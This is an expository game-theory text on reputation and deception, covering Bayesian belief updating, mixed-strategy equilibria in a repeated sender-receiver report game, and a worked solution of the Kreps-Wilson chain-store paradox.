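A sender who always tells the truth can keep surprising a sceptical receiver, but only for so long. Let $r_k=1-b_k$ be the belief that she is the truthful type. That type tells the truth for certain, so a true message that the receiver thought had probability $1-\lambda_k$ gives

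$$r_{k+1}=\frac{r_k}{1-\lambda_k}.$$

If the truth had probability at most $q$, it multiplies $r$ by at least $1/q$. True messages never lower $r$, and $r$ cannot exceed 1, so after $n$ such surprises $r_1/q^n\le1$, or

$$n\le\frac{\ln r_1}{\ln q}.$$

With $r_1=0.2$ and $q=0.7$, the right-hand side is 4.5, so there are at most four periods in which the receiver thinks the truth is no more than 70 per cent likely and then hears it, however long the game lasts. The limit rises slowly as the starting belief falls, reaching ten when $r_1=0.02$.

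Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, built a general theory of reputation on this limit. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, proves it by applying the update repeatedly, so that the belief after any number of true messages is the starting belief divided by the product of their probabilities. In the report game's equilibrium, the truth has probabilities of 0.614, 0.691, 0.795, 0.917 and 0.646 in the first five periods. Their product is 0.2, which equals the starting belief because the receiver is certain of the truthful type after the fifth true message. Three of the five messages count as surprises at $q=0.7$ because their probabilities are below 0.7.

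The limit also caps the receiver's total doubt, which is the sum of the chances of a false message along a record without lies. Since $1-\lambda\le e^{-\lambda}$, this sum is at most $\ln(1/r_1)$ in a game of any length. For $r_1=0.2$ the cap is 1.61, and the sum in the equilibrium is 1.34.

Fudenberg and Levine studied the payoff a patient player can guarantee herself. Suppose a new receiver arrives at each stage, sees the whole record, and trusts the sender only if he thinks she is at least 70 per cent likely to tell the truth. The sender earns 1 whenever a receiver trusts her and 0 otherwise, and the starting belief in the truthful type is 0.2. A strategic sender who always tells the truth fails to win trust in at most four stages. Even if these are the first four, her average payoff is at least $\beta^4$, where $\beta$ is her discount factor, or about 0.96 if $\beta=0.99$. She can always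 choose to tell the truth, so no equilibrium gives her less than this, and we can show it without solving for the equilibrium.

As Wolitzky (2024) stresses in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, receivers who see a long record of the committed type's behaviour need not conclude that the sender is that type, but they do come to expect her to go on acting like it. If they think a strategic sender would also tell the truth at this stage, a true message does not change their belief about her type. The limit in this exact form also requires receivers to observe with certainty whether each message was true, since with noisy evidence an honest sender will sometimes look like a liar.

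### Where the calculation goes wrong

A common mistake is to replace the lying probabilities with their average. In the report game's equilibrium, a malevolent sender lies half of the time once a lie has exposed her. Counting those later periods, she tells 9.95 lies in twenty messages on average, so someone who had seen only the totals could fairly say that malevolent senders lie half of the time. Ettinger and Jehiel call a receiver who applies that rate to every period "coarse". After four true messages, his belief that she is malevolent has fallen from 0.8 to 0.667, 0.5, 0.333 and 0.2, and in period 5 he sets his action at a distance of 0.1 from the message. The right distance against the equilibrium strategy is 0.354, because a malevolent sender who has told the truth four times is certain to lie in the fifth period. His expected loss exceeds the minimum by the square of the difference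 between the two distances, which is 0.065 per unit of weight, or 0.32 in a key period of weight 5.

Another mistake is to count the same evidence twice. The current belief already reflects every earlier message, so the receiver should either update it with only the newest message or start again from the initial probabilities and use the whole record. After two true messages the odds are 1.123, a belief of 0.529. If he applies both messages to these odds again, his belief falls to 0.24.

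The mistake of using evidence twice is harder to spot when the receiver learns two things in a single stage. In the numerical version of Morris's model given earlier, half of the advisers are good, a good adviser's signal is right three quarters of the time, and a bad adviser always announces 1. A good adviser announces 1 half of the time, so on hearing a 1 the investor should halve the odds that she is good, from 1 to 1/2. The state then turns out to be 1. Among advisers who announce 1, three quarters of the good ones are right and half of the bad ones are, so the odds rise by a factor of 3/2 to 3/4. His belief that she is good is now 3/7, the same as if he had updated on the announcement and the state together. An investor who halves the odds and then multiplies them by 3/4, the ratio of the two advisers' chances of announcing 1 when the state is 1, has used the announcement twice and arrives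 at 3/11. Each new factor has to be conditional on all the evidence he has already used, but the pieces of evidence don't have to be independent of one another.

The receiver's own action is never evidence about the sender, because he chose it using only what he already knew. In the derivation, the probability of his action appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. His action can still affect later updates if the sender reacts to it, for instance by lying more often to receivers who followed her last message. The evidence then comes from her next message, which he evaluates using the probability that she lies after that history.

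In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, Battigalli (2026) requires that a player not change his belief about another player's type because of his own choice, and one of his examples shows why this matters. Player 1, who is one of two types, can end the game or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 can stop and get 1, or continue and guess player 1's type, which gets him 3 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. Whatever he believes, one of the two guesses has at least an even chance of being right, so continuing is worth at least 1.5 and he should never stop. But suppose he is sure of the first type when he gets the move and would become sure of the second type if he continued. He then expects that he would guess the second type and get 0, so he stops. Nothing player 1 did could justify the change of belief. Battigalli's condition rules it out even if player 2 never gets the move in equilibrium. In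 that case Bayes' rule doesn't determine player 2's first belief, but he still can't revise it because of his own choice.

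## Finding the sender's mixed strategy from indifference

The updating rule uses the malevolent sender's lying probabilities, which we have so far taken as given. We can find them from the fact that a player who randomises in equilibrium must earn the same expected payoff from every action she mixes over, since otherwise she would drop the actions that earned less. Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, calls the method based on this fact the payoff-equating method.

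In the report game the method takes five steps.

1. Work out what each player earns in the periods after a lie has exposed the sender.
2. List the unknowns, which are the lying probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ after a clean record, meaning one with no false message in it.
3. Write the receiver's distance from the message, $d_k$, in terms of those probabilities.
4. Write down what a malevolent sender earns by telling her first lie in each period, and set these payoffs equal.
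5. Solve all the equations together.

### After a lie

Once a lie has exposed the sender, the receiver has nothing left to learn about her. Suppose that she lies in period 20 with a probability below 1/2. The receiver's best action is at a distance $d$ from the message equal to that probability, so $d < 1/2$. A lie then earns her $(1-d)^2$ and the truth only $d^2$, so she would lie every time, which contradicts the assumption. If she lies with a probability above 1/2, she would similarly tell the truth every time, so she must lie exactly half of the time. He chooses the action 1/2, and she earns a quarter of the period's weight whatever she says. Play in period 20 doesn't depend on the past, so the players treat period 19 as a single round too, and so on back to the period after the lie.

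In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a dollar if the coins match while the other wins it if they differ. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) shows that the only equilibrium is for both to choose each side half of the time, because a player who favoured one side could be exploited by the other. In the report game, only the sender randomises, because the receiver's squared loss gives him exactly one best action for each belief.

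### Why she cannot settle on one date

In equilibrium, malevolent senders cannot all wait until the key period, period 5, to lie, even though it is worth five times as much as any other. If they did and the receiver knew it, he would believe every message in periods 1 to 4 completely, so a malevolent sender would earn nothing from telling the truth. In period 5 he would expect a lie with probability 0.8 and choose a distance of 0.8, so her lie would earn $5\times0.2^2=0.2$. If she lied in period 1 instead, he would believe her, and she would earn 1 at once and a quarter of the total weight of periods 2 to 5, which makes 3 in total.

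Ettinger and Jehiel calculate that, over the first five periods, waiting earns the deceptive sender $\alpha^2\delta_5$ and lying immediately earns her $1+\frac{3+\delta_5}{4}$. When fewer than half of senders are benevolent, $\alpha^2$ is below 1/4, so waiting earns less than lying immediately, however large the key period's weight $\delta_5$ is. When more than half are benevolent, waiting can earn more if $\delta_5$ is large enough. If $\alpha=0.6$, for example, all deceptive senders can wait in equilibrium once $\delta_5$ reaches 16.

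No earlier date works either. Suppose that every malevolent sender lied in period 1. The receiver would choose a distance of 0.8, so the lie would earn the sender 0.04, plus 2 from being ignored in periods 2 to 5. A sender who told the truth instead would earn 0.64 in period 1 and convince the receiver that she was benevolent, so she could lie in period 5 and collect the full 5. Whatever date all the malevolent senders choose, the receiver distrusts messages on that date and trusts them on the others, so each sender wants to choose a different date. They therefore have to spread their first lies over several dates.

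### The equations

How she lies later does not depend on his earlier actions, so the receiver can treat each period on its own. After a clean record his distance is the chance of a false message, $d_k=b_kp_k$, where $b_k$ is his belief that she is malevolent. If she tells her first lie in period $k$, her payoff over the first five periods is

$$W_k=\sum_{l<k}\delta_l d_l^2+\delta_k(1-d_k)^2+\sum_{l=k+1}^{5}\frac{\delta_l}{4}.$$

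She earns a little from his doubts while she tells the truth, then the payoff of the lie, then a quarter of the weight in each remaining period. Periods 6 to 20 add 3.75 whichever of these dates she picks for the lie, so they don't affect the comparison. This is why, as Ettinger and Jehiel note, a game that ended after period 5 would have the same equilibrium in those five periods.

Setting $W_k$ equal to $W_{k+1}$ removes everything except the two periods concerned:

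$$\delta_k(1-2d_k)=\delta_{k+1}\left[(1-d_{k+1})^2-\tfrac14\right].$$

The left side is what she gives up in period $k$ by telling the truth instead of lying. The right side is what she gains in the next period by lying to a receiver who still has some trust in her, compared with facing one who ignores her. Solving for the later distance gives

$$d_{k+1}=1-\sqrt{\tfrac14+\frac{\delta_k}{\delta_{k+1}}(1-2d_k)}.$$

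So once we know $d_1$, we know all the other distances. The distance falls from one period to the next when both have equal weight. When the later period is worth five times as much, the receiver must doubt the sender much more in that period, or she would always wait for it.

One condition is left, and it fixes $d_1$. As we saw with the belief path, the probabilities of the true messages multiply to the starting belief $\alpha$ once the receiver is certain that the sender is benevolent. If every malevolent sender has lied by the end of period 5, then

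$$(1-d_1)(1-d_2)(1-d_3)(1-d_4)(1-d_5)=\alpha.$$

The equations confirm that the first lies stop there. With the solution found below, the formula for $d_{k+1}$ gives a distance of about −0.31 for period 6, which is impossible. Rasmusen treats a probability outside the range from 0 to 1 as a sign that either the modeller has made an arithmetic mistake or the player does not mix at that point. Here the negative distance means that no amount of trust in period 6 would make her hold back her lie in the key period.

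### Solving them

With one unknown, trial and error is enough. For a key weight of 5, $d_1=0.38$ gives later distances of 0.300, 0.194, 0.071 and 0.351, and the product on the left of the last equation is 0.211, slightly more than the required 0.2. With $d_1=0.40$ the product is 0.175. Trying values between these two leads to $d_1=0.386$, followed by 0.309, 0.204, 0.083 and 0.354, which are the values Ettinger and Jehiel publish. Dividing each distance by the belief in that period gives the lying probabilities in the belief table above, starting with $0.386/0.8=0.482$.

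To check the solution, put the published distances back into $W_k$.

| Period of first lie | Earned by earlier truths | Earned by the lie | Earned afterwards, up to period 5 | Total | Malevolent senders who choose it, per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.377 | 2.000 | 2.377 | 482 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.477 | 1.750 | 2.376 | 237 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.634 | 1.500 | 2.378 | 109 |
| 4 | 0.286 | 0.841 | 1.250 | 2.377 | 35 |
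| 5 | 0.293 | 2.087 | 0 | 2.380 | 137 |

The totals agree except in the third decimal place, where the published distances are rounded. The sender earns about 2.38 by first lying in any of the five periods.

If the receiver knew from the start that the sender was malevolent, she would earn a quarter of the total weight of 9, or 2.25. His uncertainty about her type therefore adds only 0.127 to her payoff. Lying in the key period earns her 2.087, but to reach that period without an earlier lie she must first tell the truth four times, which loses her almost all of the advantage.

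### How often she waits for the key period

The last column of the table also shows how often she uses the deceptive tactic. Multiplying the probabilities of four truths and a lie gives

$$(1-0.482)(1-0.458)(1-0.387)(1-0.203)\times1\approx0.137.$$

There is a shortcut that also explains how this figure responds to the rules. Let $x$ be the probability that a malevolent sender uses the tactic. By period 5 the malevolent senders with a clean record are exactly those who do, so the receiver's doubt is $d_5=\frac{(1-\alpha)x}{(1-\alpha)x+\alpha}$, and therefore

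$$x=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{d_5}{1-d_5}.$$

The next table gives the solution for the three versions in the experiment. The top row adds a version, solved from the same equations, in which all twenty periods have equal weight.

| Key weight | Benevolent share $\alpha$ | Distances in periods 1 to 5 | Chance of the deceptive tactic | Payoff over five periods | Payoff if her type were known |
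|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 0.427, 0.371, 0.287, 0.178, 0.054 | 0.014 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.386, 0.309, 0.204, 0.083, 0.354 | 0.137 | 2.38 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1/5 | 0.373, 0.290, 0.181, 0.058, 0.418 | 0.180 | 3.64 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 1/10 | 0.447, 0.403, 0.334, 0.237, 0.404 | 0.075 | 2.31 | 2.25 |

Raising the key weight from 5 to 10 makes the tactic more common because it makes the key period more rewarding. Suppose malevolent senders still used it 13.7 per cent of the time. The receiver would still choose a distance of 0.354 in period 5, and a lie there would earn 4.17, against 2.5 for a sender he had already caught. That advantage of 1.67 is more than a sender could give up by telling the truth in period 4, so no malevolent sender would lie in period 4. As more senders wait, the receiver grows warier of the key period and the advantage shrinks, until senders are indifferent again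 at $x=0.18$.

This also limits how common the tactic can be. By the indifference condition, the advantage in period 5 over a sender already caught is $1-2d_4$, which is less than one ordinary period's weight however large the key weight is. The receiver's doubt in period 5 therefore stays below 1/2, and the formula for $x$ keeps the share of malevolent senders who use the tactic below $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. In Ettinger and Jehiel's terms, malevolent senders who use the tactic can never outnumber benevolent senders. With $\alpha=1/5$ the limit is 0.25. Even as the key weight grows without bound, about 44 per cent of malevolent senders still lie in period 1.

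When the benevolent share falls from 1/5 to 1/10, the tactic becomes rarer because a clean record is less convincing. If malevolent senders kept using it 13.7 per cent of the time, most senders with a clean record in period 5 would be malevolent. The receiver's doubt would be 0.55, and a lie would earn the sender 1.00, less than the 1.25 she would get from a receiver who ignored her. So $x$ falls to 0.075. The receiver's doubt in period 5 is still higher than in the baseline, at 0.404 against 0.354, even though each malevolent sender is less likely to use the tactic.

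### Why there is only one solution

By the formula for $d_{k+1}$, a larger $d_1$ makes every later distance larger. Each factor in the product $(1-d_1)\cdots(1-d_5)$ then shrinks, so only one value of $d_1$ can make the product equal $\alpha$. This proves uniqueness among equilibria in which the first lie can come in any of periods 1 to 5 but no later. Ettinger and Jehiel prove that, for any key weight and any $\alpha$, the game has a single sequential equilibrium even when equilibria that skip periods or end at another date are considered.

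The uniqueness proof supposes that there are two equilibria. Let H be the one with more lying in the first period in which malevolent senders lie with different probabilities, and let L be the other. The receiver has the same beliefs in both up to that period. In that period he doubts the message more in H, so a malevolent sender who tells her first lie then earns less in H than in L. In H she lies in that period with some probability, so telling her first lie then gives her exactly her equilibrium payoff. In L it gives her at most her equilibrium payoff. Her equilibrium payoff is therefore lower in H than in L.

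While she tells the truth, a sender earns the square of the receiver's distance, so she earns less before her first lie in L, where he doubts her less, than in H. Her total in L is higher, so her first lie, whenever it comes, must earn more in L than in H. He must therefore doubt her less in that period as well. By induction on the period, he doubts her no more in L than in H until the last malevolent sender in H has lied. Some malevolent senders in L have still not lied by then, and they will lie in some later period.

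A sender in H could copy the senders in L who tell the truth until after the last expected lie in H and then lie. By then, the receiver in H is certain that anyone who has never lied is benevolent, so the lie earns her the full weight of that period. Her earlier truths also earn more than they would in L. Her total would therefore exceed the equilibrium payoff in L, which is already higher than the one in H. She would deviate, so H cannot be an equilibrium.

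The argument works only if every malevolent sender lies at some point. If some never lied, they would have to be indifferent between lying and telling the truth in period 20, when there are no later periods, and this requires a distance of 1/2. The indifference condition then gives 1/2 in period 19, and so on back to period 1. The receiver's doubts over twenty true messages would then add up to 10, but they can add up to at most 1.61 when $\alpha=1/5$.

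### Whose incentives set the probabilities

The receiver's response determines the probability, 0.482, with which the malevolent sender lies in period 1. That probability makes 0.386 his best distance, and that distance leaves her indifferent. Her own payoffs don't determine the probability, because she earns the same from all five dates and therefore from any mixture of them. If malevolent senders lied in period 1 with probability 0.3 and the receiver knew it, he would choose a distance of 0.24. With the later distances unchanged, an immediate lie would then earn 2.58 and waiting would earn 2.29, so all malevolent senders would lie in period 1.

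Rasmusen finds the sender's indifference more troubling than the objection that people don't choose at random, because the equilibrium requires her to use one particular mixture that she has no reason to prefer. One answer is to treat the probabilities as shares of a population. Each malevolent sender may have a fixed plan, with 482 in a thousand lying in period 1 and 137 waiting until period 5, and the receiver doesn't know which plan he faces. Osborne treats the two interpretations as equivalent because a player who meets a random member of the population faces the same odds either way.

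The indifference method therefore implies that changing one player's payoffs alters the opponent's equilibrium mixture and leaves the player's own unchanged. Rasmusen's example is a government that wants to help a pauper only if he looks for work, and a pauper who looks for work only if he cannot count on help. With his payoffs, the government gives aid half of the time and the pauper looks for work 20 per cent of the time. If the pauper's payoff from loafing on aid rises from 3 to 4, he still looks for work 20 per cent of the time, because that keeps the government indifferent, but the government gives aid only a third of the time. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, calls treating an opponent's equilibrium mixture as fixed odds the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, and warns that it leads people to expect a change in one player's payoffs to alter that player's own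 behaviour.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that when the players move simultaneously, this rule holds only if they choose from discrete options and the change in payoffs is small enough. The report game falls outside these limits because the receiver can choose any distance. If he could only follow the message or ignore it and choose 1/2, he would be indifferent only when the chance of a lie was 1/4, however much the key period was worth to the sender. With a continuous choice, he has a best distance for each chance of a lie. A change in her payoffs changes the distances that keep her indifferent, so her lying probabilities have to change to make those distances best for him.

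Only the sender's key weight affects how the players behave. The receiver's best distance in any period depends on the chance of a lie, not on the weight. If the key period were worth 10 to the sender and still 5 to the receiver, the players would behave as they do when it is worth 10 to both. If it were worth 10 to the receiver and still 5 to the sender, neither would change anything, although the receiver would have twice as much to lose from the lie in period 5.

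## Solving the chain-store game backwards from the last stage

In the chain-store game, a firm wants to keep up its disguise to the end, whereas the malevolent sender in the report game wants the receiver to think her honest only until she can profit from a lie. The firm, called the incumbent, has a shop in each of $N$ towns and faces one possible competitor, called the entrant, in each town. The entrants decide one after another whether to enter, and each sees everything that has happened so far. Kreps and Wilson number them backwards, so entrant $N$ moves first and entrant 1 last. At stage $n$ there are $n$ stages left, counting the current one.

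An entrant can stay out or enter. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, for instance with a price war, or acquiesce and share the market. Chance determines at the start whether the incumbent is weak or strong, and only the incumbent learns which. With $a>1$ and $0<b<1$, the payoffs in each stage are as follows.

| What happens | Entrant | Weak incumbent | Strong incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | $a$ | $a$ |
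| It enters and the incumbent acquiesces | $b$ | 0 | −1 |
| It enters and the incumbent fights | $b-1$ | −1 | 0 |

The incumbent's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs in all stages. The strong type can choose either action, but it always fights, as a committed type would, because fighting gives it a higher payoff in the current stage than accommodating and also deters later entrants.

The incumbent is the sender in this game, and its response to entry is the message. A weak incumbent loses 1 by fighting, so it fights only to make later entrants think that it may be strong, which is deception by Sobel's test. Suppose that after a fight the entrants give the strong type a probability of 1/4, while acquiescence would have shown them that the incumbent is weak. Their belief after the fight is then a mixture of the accurate belief, with weight 3/4, and the belief that the incumbent is strong,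 with weight 1/4.

### Selten's paradox

Suppose first that everybody knows the incumbent is weak. Stage 1 is the last stage, so fighting there cannot deter any later entrant. The incumbent therefore acquiesces, and entrant 1 enters. At stage 2, fighting would lower the incumbent's payoff by 1 and could not change what entrant 1 will do, so the incumbent acquiesces again, and entrant 2 enters. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage. All $N$ entrants enter, and the incumbent earns 0, although it would have earned $aN$ if they had all stayed out.

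Selten called this a paradox because deterrence seems so obviously sensible. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel 1986) retells his version, which has twenty towns. The incumbent earns 5 in a town where the entrant stays out and 2 in a town that it shares, so sharing every town earns it 40. If it fought the first seven entrants and so deterred the next nine, it would earn 45 from those nine towns alone. Wolitzky asks what entrant 101 out of a thousand should do if the incumbent has fought the first hundred. The theory has been wrong a hundred times in a row, yet it still predicts that the incumbent will share the town with entrant 101.

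Milgrom and Roberts trace the result to common knowledge. Everybody knows that the incumbent does best to acquiesce, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on, so no record of fights can change anyone's forecast. A very slight gap in this knowledge can restore deterrence. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with a case in which every entrant knows that the incumbent is weak but is unsure whether the other entrants know. Each entrant then expects the incumbent to fight to impress the others, and therefore stays out.

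Trockel accepts that some doubt about payoffs is realistic, but he wants a solution for Selten's original game, in which everyone knows them. He has the incumbent secretly choose its response before the entrant moves. The entrant must then form a belief about a choice already made, and it does best to stay out if it believes the incumbent has chosen to fight. This makes deterrence a sequential equilibrium, but a fragile one, because fighting is never better for the incumbent than acquiescing and is worse if the entrant comes in. Trockel himself finds deterrence no more plausible than before in a single stage, and he relies on a long record of fights to make it convincing.

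### The last two stages

Kreps and Wilson instead assume that the entrants initially assign a small probability to the incumbent being strong. Here $p$ denotes the current value of this probability, whereas $p_k$ in the report game was the probability of lying. Since the strong type never acquiesces, a single acquiescence proves that the incumbent is weak. Selten's argument then applies, and the incumbent earns 0 from that point on.

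An entrant cares only about its own stage. If it expects a fight with total probability $F$, counting both types of incumbent, entering earns it

$$b(1-F)+(b-1)F=b-F,$$

so it enters when $F$ is below $b$ and stays out when $F$ is above it.

At stage 1 only a strong incumbent fights, so $F=p$. Entrant 1 enters if $p<b$, stays out if $p>b$, and is indifferent if $p=b$.

Suppose entrant 2 has entered and the incumbent is weak. If $p>b$, the incumbent fights. Since both types fight, the belief stays at $p$ and entrant 1 stays out, so the weak incumbent's total payoff is $a-1>0$.

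If $p<b$, the weak incumbent can neither always fight nor always acquiesce in equilibrium. If it always fought, a fight would leave the belief at $p$ and entrant 1 would enter anyway, so the incumbent would lose 1 by fighting and gain nothing. If it always acquiesced, entrant 1 would conclude from a fight that the incumbent was strong and stay out, so a weak incumbent would gain $a-1$ by fighting. The weak incumbent must therefore randomise, which requires it to be indifferent between fighting and acquiescing. Entrant 1 must then be indifferent between entering and staying out after a fight, because if it did either for certain, the incumbent would strictly prefer one action.

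A fight at stage 2 must raise the belief that the monopolist is strong to exactly $b$. Since the strong type always fights, Bayes' rule makes the belief after a fight $p/F$, where $F$ is the total probability of a fight. Setting this equal to $b$ gives $F=p/b$. Entrant 2 enters if $F<b$, that is, if $p<b^2$.

### The rule for every stage

At stage 3 the same steps apply with $b^2$ in place of $b$, and so on backwards. If entry occurs at stage $n$ when $p$ is below $b^{n-1}$, a fight has to lift the belief to $b^{n-1}$, the level at which the next entrant is indifferent. The total probability of a fight is therefore $F=p/b^{n-1}$, and entrant $n$ enters if this is below $b$, which means

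$$p<b^n.$$

The total $F$ is made up of the strong type, which always fights, and the weak type, which fights with some probability $f$. Solving $p+(1-p)f=p/b^{n-1}$ gives

$$f=\frac{(1-b^{n-1})\,p}{(1-p)\,b^{n-1}}.$$

$f$ is the odds before the fight that the incumbent is strong, divided by the odds required after the fight.

Kreps and Wilson's first proposition is that the following strategies, with the beliefs that go with them, form a sequential equilibrium.

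- A strong incumbent always fights.
- A weak incumbent acquiesces at stage 1. At an earlier stage it fights for certain if $p\ge b^{n-1}$ and otherwise with probability $f$.
- Entrant $n$ stays out if $p>b^n$ and enters if $p<b^n$. If $p=b^n$, it stays out with probability $1/a$.

If nobody enters, the entrants learn nothing and $p$ does not change. A fight raises $p$ to $b^{n-1}$ if $p$ was positive and below that level, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the incumbent acquiesces, $p$ falls to 0 and stays there. Some of these beliefs concern events that should never happen in equilibrium, such as a fight by an incumbent that has already acquiesced, and other beliefs would also work there.

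An indifferent entrant stays out with probability $1/a$, which makes the weak incumbent indifferent between fighting and acquiescing. Suppose that a weak incumbent has just fought at stage $n$, so that the belief is $b^{n-1}$ and entrant $n-1$ is indifferent. If that entrant stays out, the incumbent earns $a$ at that stage. The belief stays at $b^{n-1}$, which is too low to keep out entrant $n-2$, so the weak incumbent expects 0 from then on. If entrant $n-1$ enters, the weak incumbent expects 0 from that stage on. Fighting at stage $n$ is therefore worth $-1+ya$ in total when entrant $n-1$ stays out with probability $y$. Acquiescing is worth 0, so the two are equal when $y=1/a$.

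As in Rasmusen's welfare example, each side's mixing probabilities depend on the other's payoffs. If $a$ rises from 2 to 4, a weak incumbent has more to gain from deterrence, but it fights as often as before because its fighting probabilities depend on the entrant's payoff $b$. Indifferent entrants now stay out a quarter of the time instead of half.

### One strong incumbent in ten

Let the prior be $p=0.1$ and $b=1/2$. The thresholds for stages 4, 3, 2 and 1 are then 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The table shows the belief each entrant holds when its turn comes, assuming the incumbent fights every entry.

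| Stage | Belief $p$ | Threshold $b^n$ | What the entrant does | Chance that a weak incumbent would fight | Total chance of a fight | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and earlier | 0.1 | 1/32 or less | Stays out | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1/16 | Stays out | 7/9 | 0.8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1/8 | Enters | 1/3 | 0.4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Stays out with probability $1/a$ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
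| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Stays out with probability $1/a$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Entrants 5 and above stay out because even a weak incumbent would fight them. Entrant 4 also stays out, because its chance of not being fought is only one in five and it needs at least one in two. Because all these entrants stay out, the belief stays at 0.1. In a game of twenty stages, the incumbent therefore keeps seventeen towns without a fight.

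Entrant 3 comes in, because the chance of a fight has dropped to 0.4 and entering earns it 0.1 on average. For a weak incumbent the formula gives

$$f=\frac{(3/4)(1/10)}{(9/10)(1/4)}=\frac13.$$

The incumbent acquiesces with probability 0.6, in which case the belief falls to 0 and the last two entrants also enter. It fights with probability 0.4, and the belief rises to 1/4. The average belief afterwards is $0.4\times\tfrac14=0.1$, which must equal the belief before the incumbent's move.

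Entrant 2 would now face a fight with probability 1/2 if it entered, so it is indifferent between entering and staying out. If it stays out, the belief is still 1/4 when entrant 1 decides. Entrant 1 then enters, because it would consider staying out only if the belief were at least 1/2. If entrant 2 enters and the incumbent fights again, the belief rises to 1/2 and entrant 1 is indifferent.

Suppose there are 1,000 incumbents, 100 of them strong, and $a=2$. When entrant 3 arrives, all the strong incumbents fight, and so do 300 of the 900 weak ones. Entrant 2 enters against half of the 400 that fought, a group of 50 strong and 150 weak incumbents. All 50 strong incumbents and 50 of the weak ones fight again. Entrant 1 stays out against half of these 100, so about 25 of the original 900 weak incumbents reach the end of the game without ever acquiescing. Rasmusen (2004), in *Kreps and Wilson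 Chainstore Paradox Article, JET 1982*, points out this possibility because it doesn't arise in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a normal, rational player always defects in the last round.

### What the doubt is worth

Let $v_n(p)$ be a weak incumbent's expected payoff from stage $n$ to the end, before entrant $n$ decides. If $p<b^n$, the entrant comes in, and the incumbent acquiesces or is indifferent between acquiescing and fighting, so it expects 0. If $p=b^n$, the entrant stays out with probability $1/a$, so the incumbent expects 1. If $p>b^n$, the entrant stays out, the incumbent collects $a$, and the belief stays at $p$ for the next stage, where the threshold is higher.

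The incumbent therefore collects $a$ at every stage until the threshold catches up with the belief. Let $k$ be the smallest number for which $b^k<p$. Entrants $n, n-1,\ldots,k$ all stay out, and there are $n-k+1$ of them. For $p<1$ this gives

$$v_n(p)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p<b^n,\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } p=b^n,\\[2pt] a(n-k+1) & \text{if } p>b^n,\end{cases}$$

with 1 added in the last case if $p$ happens to equal $b^{k-1}$, because entrant $k-1$ is then indifferent.

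The formula also shows why a weak incumbent would fight an early entrant that came in by mistake. With the numbers above and $a=2$, suppose entrant 10 enters. Acquiescing earns 0 now and 0 later. Fighting costs 1, leaves the belief at 0.1, and keeps out entrants 9 to 4, which is worth 12, so the incumbent is 11 better off fighting. At stage 3 it has no comparable future profits to protect, and it is indifferent between fighting and acquiescing.

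A weak incumbent can gain a lot even when entrants have only a very small doubt that it is weak. The next table gives its expected payoff in a game of twenty stages with $b=1/2$ and $a=2$, where it would earn 40 if every entrant stayed out.

| Prior probability that the incumbent is strong | Entrants sure to stay out | Weak incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| One in a million | Entrant 20 | 2 |
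| One in a thousand | Entrants 20 to 10 | 22 |
| One in a hundred | Entrants 20 to 7 | 28 |
| One in ten | Entrants 20 to 4 | 34 |

Kreps and Wilson point out that with a prior of one in a thousand, an entrant with more than ten stages left stays out because the incumbent would fight it for certain. This is because $(1/2)^{10}$ is 1/1024, just below the prior. Entrant 10 also stays out, though a weak incumbent might not fight it. Dividing the prior by ten adds only three or four stages in which entry can occur, however long the game is. As $N$ grows, the incumbent's average payoff per stage therefore tends to $a$ for any positive prior. With a prior of zero, it is 0 for every $N$.

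The number of exposed stages at the end depends on $b$, the entrant's gain from entering unopposed. If $b=0.9$, an entrant comes in unless it is at least 90 per cent sure of a fight. With a prior of one in a thousand, the incumbent then needs at least 66 stages before it deters anyone for certain. With a prior of one in ten and twenty stages, the threshold for entrant 20 is about 0.12, so it enters at once and a weak incumbent's expected payoff is zero. Wolitzky states that entry is confined to a fixed number of final stages, but that number can exceed the total number of stages in the game.

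The limit on how often the truth can surprise a sceptical receiver also explains why the number is fixed. An entrant comes in only if it gives a fight a probability of at most $b$, so a fight surprises it. Starting from 0.1 with $b=1/2$, this can happen at most three times. Kreps and Wilson use the same limit to explain why entry comes late. In a long series, a weak incumbent that kept fighting would meet only a few entrants and collect $a$ from all the others. It would therefore certainly fight early in the game, and the early entrants know this and stay out.

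Discounting reduces what the incumbent gains by deterring later entrants. With a discount factor of $\beta$, fighting at stage $n$ is worth $-1+\beta ya$ when the next entrant stays out with probability $y$, so indifference requires $y=1/(\beta a)$. This is a valid probability only if $\beta\ge1/a$, and above this value nothing else in the equilibrium changes. Even in an endless game, deterring every later entrant is worth only $a\beta/(1-\beta)$. If $\beta<1/(a+1)$, this is less than the 1 lost in a single fight, so a weak incumbent acquiesces to the first entrant. For $a=2$ the two cut-offs are 1/2 and 1/3. Between them deterrence still works early in a long game, but the last stages are more complicated, as they also are when $a<1$.

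Milgrom and Roberts reach the same pattern of play without any randomising. In their model, each incumbent has its own cost of fighting and each entrant has its own alternative use for its money, so nearly every firm has a single best choice. Rivals cannot see these payoffs, so they still have to treat the choice as a matter of probability. This builds the population reading of a mixed strategy into the model. They also find that as the initial doubt shrinks towards zero, so does the probability of a fight ever taking place, but the fear of one still deters entrants.

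### Compared with the report game

In both games, one type always behaves the same way, and another can imitate it by giving up some payoff. If the imitator lies or acquiesces once, it permanently reveals itself, and play continues as if everybody had always known its type.

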